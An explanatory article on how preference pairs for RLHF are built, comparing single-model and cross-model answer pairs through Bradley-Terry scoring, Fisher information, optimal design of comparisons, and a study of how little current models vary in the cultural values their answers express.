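# Comparing Different AI Models to Learn What People Value

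## From comparing answers to a record of what people prefer

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human comparisons. A person types a request, reads two candidate answers and picks the better one. The two answers and the vote make up a preference pair. Meta gathered over a million such pairs for one family of models, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Training on the votes, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes a model towards answers that people like. The votes are also evidence about the voters, and how good that evidence is depends on which two answers they saw. The answers may both come from one model (a single-model pair) or from different models with different habits (a cross-model pair).

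*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." A typical model might reply "Remember that healing takes time", and on a second try it might say that grief passes slowly and there is no need to hurry. A voter choosing between them will go by small differences, perhaps that one sounds a little warmer or is shorter. A devout voter and an atheist could easily pick the same answer, so we can't learn anything about their faith from the vote.

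If the first reply is instead paired with one from an agent with a different habit, beginning "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", the devout voter and the atheist can disagree. One vote still proves little, since the religious answer may also have been kinder or better written, but a preference about religion can at least show up. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that hardly ever writes the religious answer will hardly ever produce this pair, however many votes the developer pays for. The record then fills up with secular answers marked "preferred", and a careless reader could conclude that voters prefer secular answers when they hardly ever had a religious one to choose.

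### From a vote to a trained model

Developers ask for comparisons because judging answers is easier than writing them. Few people could write the ideal reply to a grieving stranger, but most can say which of two replies they would rather get. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

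To learn from the votes a developer needs a rule that connects them to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score s, and it turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a voter prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose that for some group of voters the religious answer has a score of 1.5 and the secular one 0.5. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the religious answer should win 73 votes in 100. If the scores were equal, each answer should win half. The prediction depends only on the gap, so anything that adds the same amount to both scores does not affect it. This is the formal reason why comparing two secular answers cannot teach a model how much its users care about religion.

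The formula can fit real votes well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula's predictions with hired workers' choices and found a very close match for a model trained only on votes about helpfulness. But a good fit doesn't establish what the score means. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert complains that one number has to represent honesty, tone, length, taste and much else, along with the voting interface's influence on people's choices.

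Votes can be used to train a chatbot in several ways. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the chosen answers and ignores the rejected ones. Another way is to use both to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number as a score. Training adjusts the reward model to score chosen answers above rejected ones, by gaps that make the recorded votes likely under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has voted on. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model.

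Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the chatbot's own probabilities can replace the reward model's score. An answer scores highly if the model being trained makes it much more likely than the starting model did. (The full formula has another term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.) Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is stronger when the model currently scores the rejected answer higher. After a vote for the religious reply in the second grief pair, DPO makes that reply more likely and the secular one less likely. A vote on the near-copies changes little except the model's wording, because the two replies differ in little else.

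In practice, developers use these methods together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers trained a reward model on the votes, then had the latest chatbot write several answers to each prompt, typically 10 to 30. They kept the answer the reward model scored highest for each prompt and used these answers for SFT. Then they ran DPO on the most recent batches of votes. They went through the whole cycle six times.

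### Where the two answers come from

The easiest way to get two answers to compare is to ask one model the same question twice. The answers can differ because a language model draws each next word at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this method for the first part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful reply or, in a separate exercise, the more harmful one. One model produced all the replies in that part, which has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. A higher temperature makes the wording more varied, but Zhang and colleagues tried three settings and found no steady relation between temperature and how much the values in the answers varied.

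A developer with several versions of its own model can compare their answers. For Llama 2, Meta took the two answers from two variants and also varied the temperature. For Llama 3, it used two different in-house models for every prompt, some with different training data or a speciality such as code. Bai and colleagues also ran several versions at once in the last phase of their project, so HH-RLHF contains both pairs from a single version and pairs from two different versions.

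Other datasets use models from unrelated developers. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues sent each of about 64,000 prompts to four models picked at random from a pool of 17. They deliberately included small and large models from the same family so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. GPT-4 rated the answers, so the dataset records a model's preferences and provides only indirect evidence of people's. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses human raters and always compares answers from two different models, also drawn from a pool of 17. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a successor to UltraFeedback, uses 30 models from 12 families.

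Arena data come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors send their own prompt to two anonymous models and vote for one of the answers or a tie. The site uses these votes to rank the models, and researchers reuse the votes as preference data.

PRISM includes both cross-model and same-model pairs of answers within one conversation, which is unusual. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The model with the highest-rated answer then gave two answers at every later turn. These same-model answers were more alike in style and content, and their ratings were closer together. This is consistent with cross-model pairs being easier to tell apart, but the design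 weakens the evidence a little because in the later turns people saw only the model they already liked best.

The last method keeps one model and changes its instructions. Lambert describes how developers ask for a goldfish poem twice, once requiring every sentence to start with "g" and once without that requirement. They then mark the first poem as preferred for a prompt that includes the requirement. Cui and colleagues added different principles to the models' instructions to get different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

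### What makes an agent different

An agent here is a model considered as a source of behaviour, and a tendency is a way the agent behaves across many prompts. An agent that mentions faith in 2 out of 100 replies to messages about loss has a different tendency from one that does so in 60. If the first agent mentions faith in one reply, that is chance variation, and its next reply probably won't mention it.

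Under this definition, neither the maker nor the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) determine whether two agents differ. Models from two companies may behave almost alike, and on values they mostly seem to, since the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues examined all lean the same way in English. One model given two different instructions may behave like two quite different agents. A pair of answers from that model is still a single-model pair, because the label only records where the answers came from. Difference also has to be judged trait by trait, since two agents can write answers of very different lengths and still agree on what a mourner needs to hear.

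### Why developers prefer a model's own answers

Many developers go to some trouble to collect votes on answers from the model they are training, which may seem odd if different agents make for better comparisons. Such answers are called on-policy data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs from the model in training or a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version). Lambert uses the term more loosely, for anything from the current family of models.

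The main argument for collecting votes on the chatbot's own answers is that a reward model has to score what the chatbot writes, which changes during training. Meta's engineers warned in *Llama 2* that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has seen, so they gathered fresh votes on the newest version before each round of training. DPO gives a similar reason, that lowering the probability of an answer the model would never have written does little to improve its behaviour. The drawback is that somebody has to keep labelling new answers, while an old dataset can be reused for free.

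Some experiments support the preference. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained one reward model on answer pairs written by the small model in training and another on pairs written by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbot trained with the first reward model won 26.8% of its comparisons, against 22.4% with the second, and also did better on a medical benchmark. Mixing both kinds of pair raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not change the medical score. The researchers took this as a sign that the outside answers had taught superficial features. GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the win rates are less reliable than the medical scores. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs from the model itself did about as well as multi-model pairs on general tasks and clearly better on safety.

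Lambert also cites *RewardBench 2* (2025), which found that results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different base model than the chatbot or trained on different prompts. This evidence is less direct, because neither mismatch is quite the same as having people vote on another model's answers.

Training on a model's own answers doesn't always have the advantage. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used DPO to train models either on their own answers or on those in UltraFeedback, with the same automatic judge labelling both. They then measured how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers, correcting for length. Llama 3 rose from 24.6% to 34.0% when trained on its own answers, but only to 27.7% on UltraFeedback's. Zephyr, which started out weaker, rose from 8.1% to 13.7% on its own answers and to 20.8% on UltraFeedback's.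 After that first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on its own answers raised Zephyr to 33.3%, while more training on UltraFeedback raised it only to 23.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse answers to learn what people like, and later needs good answers close to its own.

Another argument for on-policy data is that it protects what a model already knows. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes most of reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to on-policy data. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) found no consistent benefit of this kind once the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was controlled. On-policy data did give better results on harder versions of one arithmetic task. The student models in that study copied a teacher model and used no votes, so the findings apply to preference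 pairs only by analogy.

None of this is strictly a case against cross-model pairs. The Gemini pairs in *Chasing the Tail* were off-policy even though both answers in each pair came from one model. Llama 3's pairs came from two models, but both were Meta's own recent work. A developer can compare different models and still have on-policy data if those models are closely related to the one being trained.

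### Clearer and more informative

Arguments for comparing different agents often combine two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the comparisons are clearer, meaning that raters are surer of their choices and agree with each other more. The second is that the comparisons are more informative, meaning that the votes reveal more about what the raters value.

Nearly everyone shown a fluent answer and a garbled one will confidently choose the fluent one, but that choice reveals almost nothing about their values. Votes on the religious and secular replies to the grieving user could reveal much more, even if they split evenly. If half the raters are devout and half are not, each rater may be quite sure while the group is evenly divided. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes would give the two replies equal scores, as it would for two near-copies that nobody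 could tell apart. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing who cast which vote or how strongly each person felt.

Developers already select for half of this. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the rater had marked the weakest possible preference, and Meta kept only the top two of four preference levels for Llama 3. This kind of filter removes pairs of nearly identical answers, but it keeps both the religious pair and the garbled pair because it selects by how sure each rater was, not by how the answers differed. If two companies' models differ mainly in length and layout, their answers could easily pass the filter without showing a developer what a grieving person wants to hear.

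## How much a single comparison can tell

Statisticians have a formula for how much one vote reveals about the person who cast it. To apply it, suppose that a rater scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. For the replies to the grieving user, we can use two features. Value is how much the reply draws on religious faith, and style is how long and elaborate it is. Suppose the rater's true weights are 1 for value and 0.5 for style, so an extra unit of value raises the score twice as much as an extra unit of style.

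Write w for the two weights and d for the differences between answer A and answer B on the two features. The gap between the scores is then

w · d = (value weight × value difference) + (style weight × style difference)

and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this gap into p, the probability that the rater picks A. Fitting a reward model to votes is therefore logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A real reward model has far more than two features and learns them in training, but its last step usually has this same form, a weighted sum.

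### The information in one vote

Suppose a researcher sees only the votes and wants to recover the weights. Let y be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. Take the log of the probability of the vote that actually came in, and ask how fast it changes as the weights change. The answer is (y − p)d. So each vote pulls the estimated weights along the direction in which the two answers differ, and it pulls harder when the result was a surprise. The information in the vote is the average of this quantity multiplied by itself. Since y equals 1 with probability p, the average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), which gives

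information from one vote = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

The last part is the outer product of d with itself, a table of the products of every pair of feature differences. With two features, it contains the squared value difference, the squared style difference, and the product of the two differences, which appears twice. Statisticians call the whole expression Fisher information. Information from separate votes adds up, and a larger total means a smaller error in the estimated weights.

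Because of the outer product, a vote can reveal a feature's weight only if the answers differ on that feature. If both answers are equally religious, the entry for that feature is zero however many people vote. The entry grows with the square of the difference, so ten times the difference counts for a hundred times as much. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a vote is also less informative when its outcome is predictable. The factor peaks at 0.25, when either answer is equally likely to win, and shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes certain to win. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a vote with a predictable outcome to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which offers little insight into how good either player is.

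Three invented pairs show how the factors combine for the rater with weights 1 and 0.5.

| Pair | Difference (value, style) | Score gap | p | p(1 − p) | Information about value weight | Information about style weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.246 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Cross-model | (1.5, −1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Lopsided | (1.5, 7) | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.33 |

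The single-model pair has the least predictable outcome of the three, but its two replies are so alike that a vote between them provides little information about the value weight. A vote on the cross-model pair provides about 45 times as much. If the researcher already knew the style weight, 100 cross-model votes would give the value weight with a standard error of about 0.15. With 100 single-model votes, the standard error would be about 1, as large as the weight itself, and it would take about 4,500 such votes to match the precision of the cross-model estimate.

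The lopsided pair differs as much on value as the cross-model pair. But A is also so much longer and more elaborate that it wins 993 times in 1,000, and its religious content hardly affects the result. The vote still provides some information about the rater's taste in style.

The names of the first two pairs are only illustrative, since two companies' models may also treat religion alike.

A pair can be very informative even when one answer is the clear favourite. If the answers differ on only one feature, the pair is most informative at a score gap of about 2.4, where the favourite wins 92% of the time. A closer result is better when a second feature favours the other answer. Suppose the religious reply is much shorter, with a difference of (1.5, −3). The rater's two tastes then cancel, p is 0.5, and the information about value rises to 0.56, the most that any pair with this value difference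 can give.

### When value and style always differ together

The table's figures for value assume that the researcher knows the style weight. In practice the researcher knows neither the value weight nor the style weight, which is a problem if every comparison is between the same two agents. Suppose one agent always writes the more religious and shorter reply, so that every pair differs by (1.5, −1). Among raters with weights (1, 0.5), this reply wins 73% of the votes. It would also win 73% among raters with weights (0, −1), who don't care about religion and dislike long answers.

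In fact, every set of weights of the form

(1, 0.5) + t(1, 1.5)

predicts the same votes, whatever the number t. Moving along this line adds 1.5t to the score gap through the value feature and takes 1.5t away through style. More votes will pin down the 73% more exactly, but they'll never show which raters produced it. Statistical adjustment for style can't help either, because style and value never vary apart.

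A pair with matched style can distinguish between weights that fit the earlier votes equally well. Suppose the replies differ by (1.5, 0), so that one is more religious and both are equally long. Raters with weights (1, 0.5) pick the religious reply 82% of the time, those who only dislike length pick it 50% of the time, and those with weights (2, 2) pick it 95% of the time. If the researcher collects equal numbers of both kinds of pair, all the usable information about value comes from the matched pairs, at about 0.34 per vote, and the other pairs determine the style weight. The single-model pair from the table could also distinguish between these weights, since its differences run in another direction, but it would take about eleven times as many votes.

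*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a similar real case. The researchers used different rules for pairing answers to build datasets from the same prompts, then trained a reward model on each dataset and scored it on RewardBench 2. Random pairs from the full pool of models raised the score by 0.278 over the starting model. Always pairing the same two models, a very small and a large version of Qwen 3, raised it by only 0.100, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the fixed pairing used no judge and always counted the large model's answer as the better one. For DPO, though, the fixed pairing gave the highest average gain of any rule, 0.137 against 0.046 for random pairs. It seems that training on one repeated contrast can improve a chatbot but teach a reward model relatively little about what makes answers good.

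### Planning which votes to collect

Human votes cost much more than candidate answers, so a developer can generate many possible pairs and pay for votes on only the most informative ones. Optimal design is the statistical theory of how to allocate a fixed number of measurements. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applies it to preference questions with a method named Dope.

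Dope divides the votes among the questions to make the determinant of the total information as large as possible. The determinant is a number that is zero whenever some combination of weights remains unmeasured. If every pair in a collection differs by (1.5, −1), the determinant is zero however the developer divides the votes. Once matched-style pairs are also available, splitting the votes evenly between the two kinds gives the largest determinant. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960 shows that the shares that maximise the determinant also minimise the uncertainty about the worst-measured question, and Mukherjee and colleagues extend this theorem to lists of answers. The plan never needs many distinct questions, and three are enough when there are two features.

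The value of p depends on the weights, which nobody knows before the voting starts. Mukherjee and colleagues get around this by assuming that the weights and features stay within fixed limits, so that p(1 − p) can't fall below some minimum, and then leaving p(1 − p) out. A developer can then plan all the comparisons in advance from the feature differences alone. But the developer can't identify lopsided pairs this way, and their large feature differences make them look very informative.

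Planning helps most when a feature is rare. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which only one question in a large collection is relevant to a certain feature. If the developer picks questions at random, the guarantee on the error gets worse as the collection grows, because the relevant question is rarely picked. Dope's guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the collection. Religious replies could easily be such a feature in a chatbot's output.

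In a test on 2,000 questions with answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, Dope needed 150 rounds of feedback to order the answers as well as the closest competing method did after 500. On 2,000 questions from HH-RLHF, Dope needed 300 rounds and the closest competing method needed 1,000. The researchers simulated the feedback in both tests using weights estimated from real data, so the simulated raters were guaranteed to follow the assumed formula.

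*Reviving The Classics* keeps the factor p(1 − p) and estimates it from the latest reward model, which is retrained after each batch of votes. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on prompts from HH-RLHF, using answers from three open models and replacing human voters with an existing reward model. The two rules that used the full formula gave the best and steadiest results. Choosing the smallest predicted gaps, choosing the largest, and spreading the feature differences widely while ignoring p all did worse. But Mukherjee and colleagues had found no benefit from a more adaptive version of their own design when each question had two answers, so it isn't settled whether estimating p helps.

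Some errors in the weights harm the chatbot's quality more than others. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs to reduce the errors that would most affect the chatbot after DPO. They prove that their measure governs how well DPO, or any other method, can do with a given number of votes. The proof assumes at least two clearly different answers to each prompt. They note that if the answers are all near-duplicates, some weights can't be learned no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

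Han and colleagues simulated a rule close to ordinary single-model sampling, which draws both answers in proportion to how often the starting model would write them. It did poorly, and in one set-up more votes hardly improved it. Planned pairs from the same set of answers did much better. So a developer can gain a good deal without a second model, provided the first one writes the unusual answer at least occasionally. Compared with Dope, the new design cut the remaining shortfall in quality by 4% to 44%, depending on the number of votes. Han and colleagues also used the design to choose half of the pairs in HH-RLHF, which already had human votes. A small chatbot trained on that half won more of its comparisons, as judged by GPT-4.1, than one trained on an arbitrary half.

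Designs of this kind can also specify where the answers come from. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) describes a method for choosing the policies that generate the items for comparison, to learn as much as possible about the preference weights. For cross-model pairs, this would mean choosing the agents as well as the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a developer can also choose which annotators to ask.

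### Large gaps or close calls

Other researchers recommend keeping the pairs with the largest score gaps, which seems to contradict a formula that gives little weight to comparisons with predictable outcomes. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a first reward model on all the votes and use it to score both answers in every pair. They call the gap between the two scores the Preference Difference, discard the pairs where it is smallest, and train a new reward model on the rest.

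Lin and colleagues start from the fact that most pairs receive one vote. If 70% of raters would prefer A and the one rater asked picks A, training treats A as the certain winner. They calculate the squared error this causes in the training objective and conclude that it shrinks when p is high and similar across pairs. The calculation is less convincing than the experiments because it treats p and the score gap as independent, although p is computed from the gap. Without that assumption, the error for a single pair is (1 − p)² times the squared gap, which is zero for a tie, rises until the gap reaches about 1.3, and only then falls.

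Lin and colleagues trained three chatbots on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those the original raters had chosen. The filter raised the win rate from 64.8% to 69.9% for OpenLlama 3B, from 80.1% to 89.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 64.3% to 75.0% for Mistral 7B. Keeping 40% to 60% of the data worked best, depending on the model. Random subsets gave much smaller gains or none. Reward models trained on the filtered data predicted held-out votes about as accurately as the others, and differed mainly in being more confident.

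Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the pairs twelve times each. It agreed with the original human label less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest gaps.

Much of the apparent conflict with the formula comes from comparing rules that serve different purposes. The formula helps a developer decide which votes to collect, and it assumes that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training finds the best-fitting weights. Under those assumptions, discarding votes can't help. Lin and colleagues, however, already had the votes and were choosing which to keep. Raters often disagree when two answers are alike, and in real training a large network can memorise a label that a second rater would have reversed. Dropping such pairs removes noise but also loses some information. That loss may explain why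 results got worse when the filter was too strict, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

The gaps left after filtering were also fairly moderate. Filtering raised the average gap from 1.1–1.3 to 1.9–2.1. At the higher averages, the favourite would win 87% to 89% of votes, still below the 92% at which a pair differing on a single feature is most informative.

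The two rules conflict over some pairs. The lopsided pair has a gap of 5, so the filter keeps it even though it carries little information about value. The pair that differs by (1.5, −3) has a gap of zero, so the filter drops it even though it is the most informative example about value. The filter would also drop the religious and secular replies if devout and non-devout raters split evenly over them, because their pooled scores would then be equal. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants a cleaner training signal, but it removes some of the best evidence for someone studying what people value.

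*ActiveUltraFeedback* suggests that the better choice depends on what the developer is training. For DPO, two rules that selected pairs with large predicted gaps gave average gains of 0.127 and 0.120, while a rule that selected the most uncertain pairs gave only 0.016. For reward models, the uncertain pairs did nearly as well, with a gain of 0.297 compared with 0.312 and 0.339 for the other two rules. A language model supplied all the labels, so the experiment can't show which pairs reveal more about people.

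Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two approaches. They look for pairs to which a separate reward model assigns a large gap and the chatbot in training assigns a small one, reasoning that the chatbot can still learn from them. For two chatbots, training on the 40% of pairs that scored highest on this measure produced length-corrected win rates 2.5 and 6.2 percentage points higher than training on a random 40%. Any such method depends on which model it uses to estimate the gap. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between gaps computed from a chatbot's own probabilities and those from an external reward model. Its method gives low priority to a pair if any one source puts the gap near zero.

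Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for using close calls, but for the narrower goal of predicting which answer wins, regardless of by how much. Once the votes show that the gap between two answers is clearly above zero, they stop collecting votes to measure it, even if its size is still very uncertain. They criticise determinant-based designs for reducing uncertainty that can't change the predicted winner. That objection is sensible if the aim is to rank answers. But someone who wants to know how much religion matters to raters compared with length needs the sizes of the weights, and the extra votes help estimate them.

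### Measuring whole datasets

Most researchers reuse existing votes, so they have to choose between datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) propose measuring a dataset's scale, resistance to noise and information content. They tried these measures on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and a set of arena votes.

Adding more pairs helped less than one might expect. On a general test of reward models, training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. To measure resistance to noise, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of pairs. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B kept about 93% of its peak accuracy on UltraFeedback and 95% on the arena votes, but only 79% on HH-RLHF. The swaps mostly made the reward models less confident and seldom reversed their predictions. This agrees with the cross-model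 example, where getting 30% of the labels wrong lowers the favourite's share from 73% to 59%, which is still a majority.

The researchers measure how much information a pair holds by how similar its two answers are. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pairs with a similarity below 0.8 count as high in information. HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback, which uses a wider mix of models. When the researchers trained reward models on high-information pairs alone, only the smallest, with 350 million parameters, often did better than when trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. For models with a billion parameters or more, the choice of pairs made little difference.

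This result is evidence against the simple idea that any dissimilar pair is a good one. It is weaker evidence against the formula, which also depends on how predictable the vote is and which features differ, while a similarity score reflects only the overall distance between two answers. The lopsided pair could easily pass a test for dissimilarity, and so could a thousand pairs that all differ by (1.5, −1).

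## Whether today's models differ in the values they express

Pairs of answers from different models can help researchers study values only if the models express different values. Zhang and colleagues at Meta tested this by asking 15,000 people which answers they preferred and comparing their choices with what 21 models wrote for the same prompts. They found that people's preferences varied a great deal, while the models' answers varied very little. They concluded that developers should ask one model for diverse answers, which worked much better in their experiments than collecting ordinary answers from many models.

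### Two scales for values

The study uses two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride, while secular-rational values emphasise reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change. The religious reply to the grieving user would fall towards the traditional end. The second scale runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values include protecting the environment, equality for women and minorities, and having a say in public decisions.

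Two scales can't capture everything people care about. Zhang and colleagues treat them as a minimum, reasoning that data that miss these broad differences will probably miss finer ones too. They had also run a pilot in which about 200 people in each country judged sample answers and wrote some of their own. The two scales distinguished people's preferences better than the alternatives, individualism and views on gender roles.

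### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help choosing electronics for a five-year-old niece. Each prompt came with four short answers. Two came from opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts used the two Inglehart-Welzel scales.

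A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Averaging these gave each person a score on each scale. The scores varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday requests, whereas the World Values Survey covers topics like God and abortion.

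The researchers then had each of the 21 models answer every prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o rated where each answer fell relative to the balanced answer that people had seen. Its ratings had matched the hand-made labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the scale. In English, nearly all the models scored in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of the people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each scale.

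That figure probably overstates the gap. The human scores leave out every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, because that answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave people two answers to choose from at one end of the scale. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Since each participant saw only about seven prompts per scale, an average American's score on each scale is based on about three choices. Someone with no leaning, choosing at random among the other three answers, would score one third or less 37% of the time and two thirds or more another 37%. Each model's score averages many more answers, so it is much less noisy. When the researchers included Llama's answer, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and the other scale stayed balanced.

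Americans' liking for the ordinary answer could also mean that many of them are happy with what models already write. Or the ordinary answer may just have been better written than the answers composed to represent a value.

A second measurement by Zhang and colleagues doesn't depend on the human scores and matters more for preference data. They checked how often a set of four answers from one model contained each kind, since voters usually see at most four. Averaged over the models, 15% of sets had at least one traditional answer and 30% had at least one survival answer. With negatively correlated sampling, these figures rose to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction was only to express diverse values and didn't name either scale. So the models can write traditional answers but seldom do so by default.

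The models were less uniform in other languages. Their answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but varied more, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia's importance, Llama 3.1 8B stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found something similar with newer models and personal dilemmas from ten countries. Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned towards individualism by almost the same amount, and Gemini leaned that way somewhat less. When the question was in a country's own language, Claude became more collectivist, Gemini became more individualist and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The values in Claude's and Gemini's answers may therefore differ more in Hindi than in English.

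### Training on three sets of answers

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a model could learn a value preference from different sets of candidate answers. They took about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM for training and 600 for testing, and used three sets of answers to the same prompts:

- four answers from Llama 3.3 70B, sampled separately
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models (not the same 21 as in the survey)
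- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together under the diverse-values instruction

GPT-4o then played a voter who cares about only one thing. In separate runs, it chose the most traditional, the most secular-rational, the most survival-oriented and the most self-expressive answer to each prompt.

The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models in four ways. The simplest was to put ten examples of chosen answers in the prompt. The others were SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The same judge then compared each adapted model with the original. A win rate of 50% means no overall shift towards the target value. The table gives the results for DPO, first for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and then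 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

| Target value | One model | 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |

The other two fine-tuning methods gave similar results. Most win rates were between 70% and 90% with the diverse-values answers and near 50% with the others. The main exception was secular-rational values, for which win rates rose only to between 55% and 70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Putting ten examples in the prompt was much less effective than fine-tuning for most values, though it worked well for self-expression.

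Many of the results near 50% probably consist mostly of ties, where the judge found no difference in values between the adapted model and the original. If the judge had picked a winner at random on each of 600 prompts, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, but the reported margins for traditional and secular-rational values are mostly around half a point when the answers came from ordinary sampling.

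The first two columns of the table are the study's closest thing to a direct test of single-model against cross-model comparisons. Using 21 models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, which a single model rarely expresses. With SFT alone, for example, the smaller Llama's win rate for survival values was 47% after training on one model's answers and 61% after training on answers from 21 models. Using more models didn't consistently help with the other two values. But the columns differ in more than the number of models, since PRISM's answers also came from earlier models and were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments).

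### An AI judge and an open request for diversity

No person voted in the training experiment. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for their negative result, because the same judge supplied the labels and scored the trained models. If a model can't learn the judge's preference even from the judge's own labels, the candidate answers must lack the necessary variation. This seems right, but the judge considered only which answer was more traditional, or more self-expressive. People also care about accuracy, tone and length, so we can't tell from the high win rates in the last column how well the method would work with them.

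The judge's task may also have been easier with the diverse-values answers because some of them state their values outright. When a user wanted to chat while procrastinating, one of Llama's four replies began "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". A model trained on such answers opened its reply about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". A judge can spot a phrase like that more easily than a change in the advice itself. When the researchers later collected votes from people, they told the model to leave out such openings, but the training experiment used the simpler instruction. Some of the gain may therefore come from these phrases rather than from differences in the advice.

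The comparison between one model and 21 is also uneven, because the researchers asked only the single model for diverse values. The experiment shows that this request does more than adding models does, but not whether 21 models given the same request would do better still, which the researchers didn't test. They acknowledge that their case for the new method is weaker than their case against the old ones, because they tested the new method on only two value scales.

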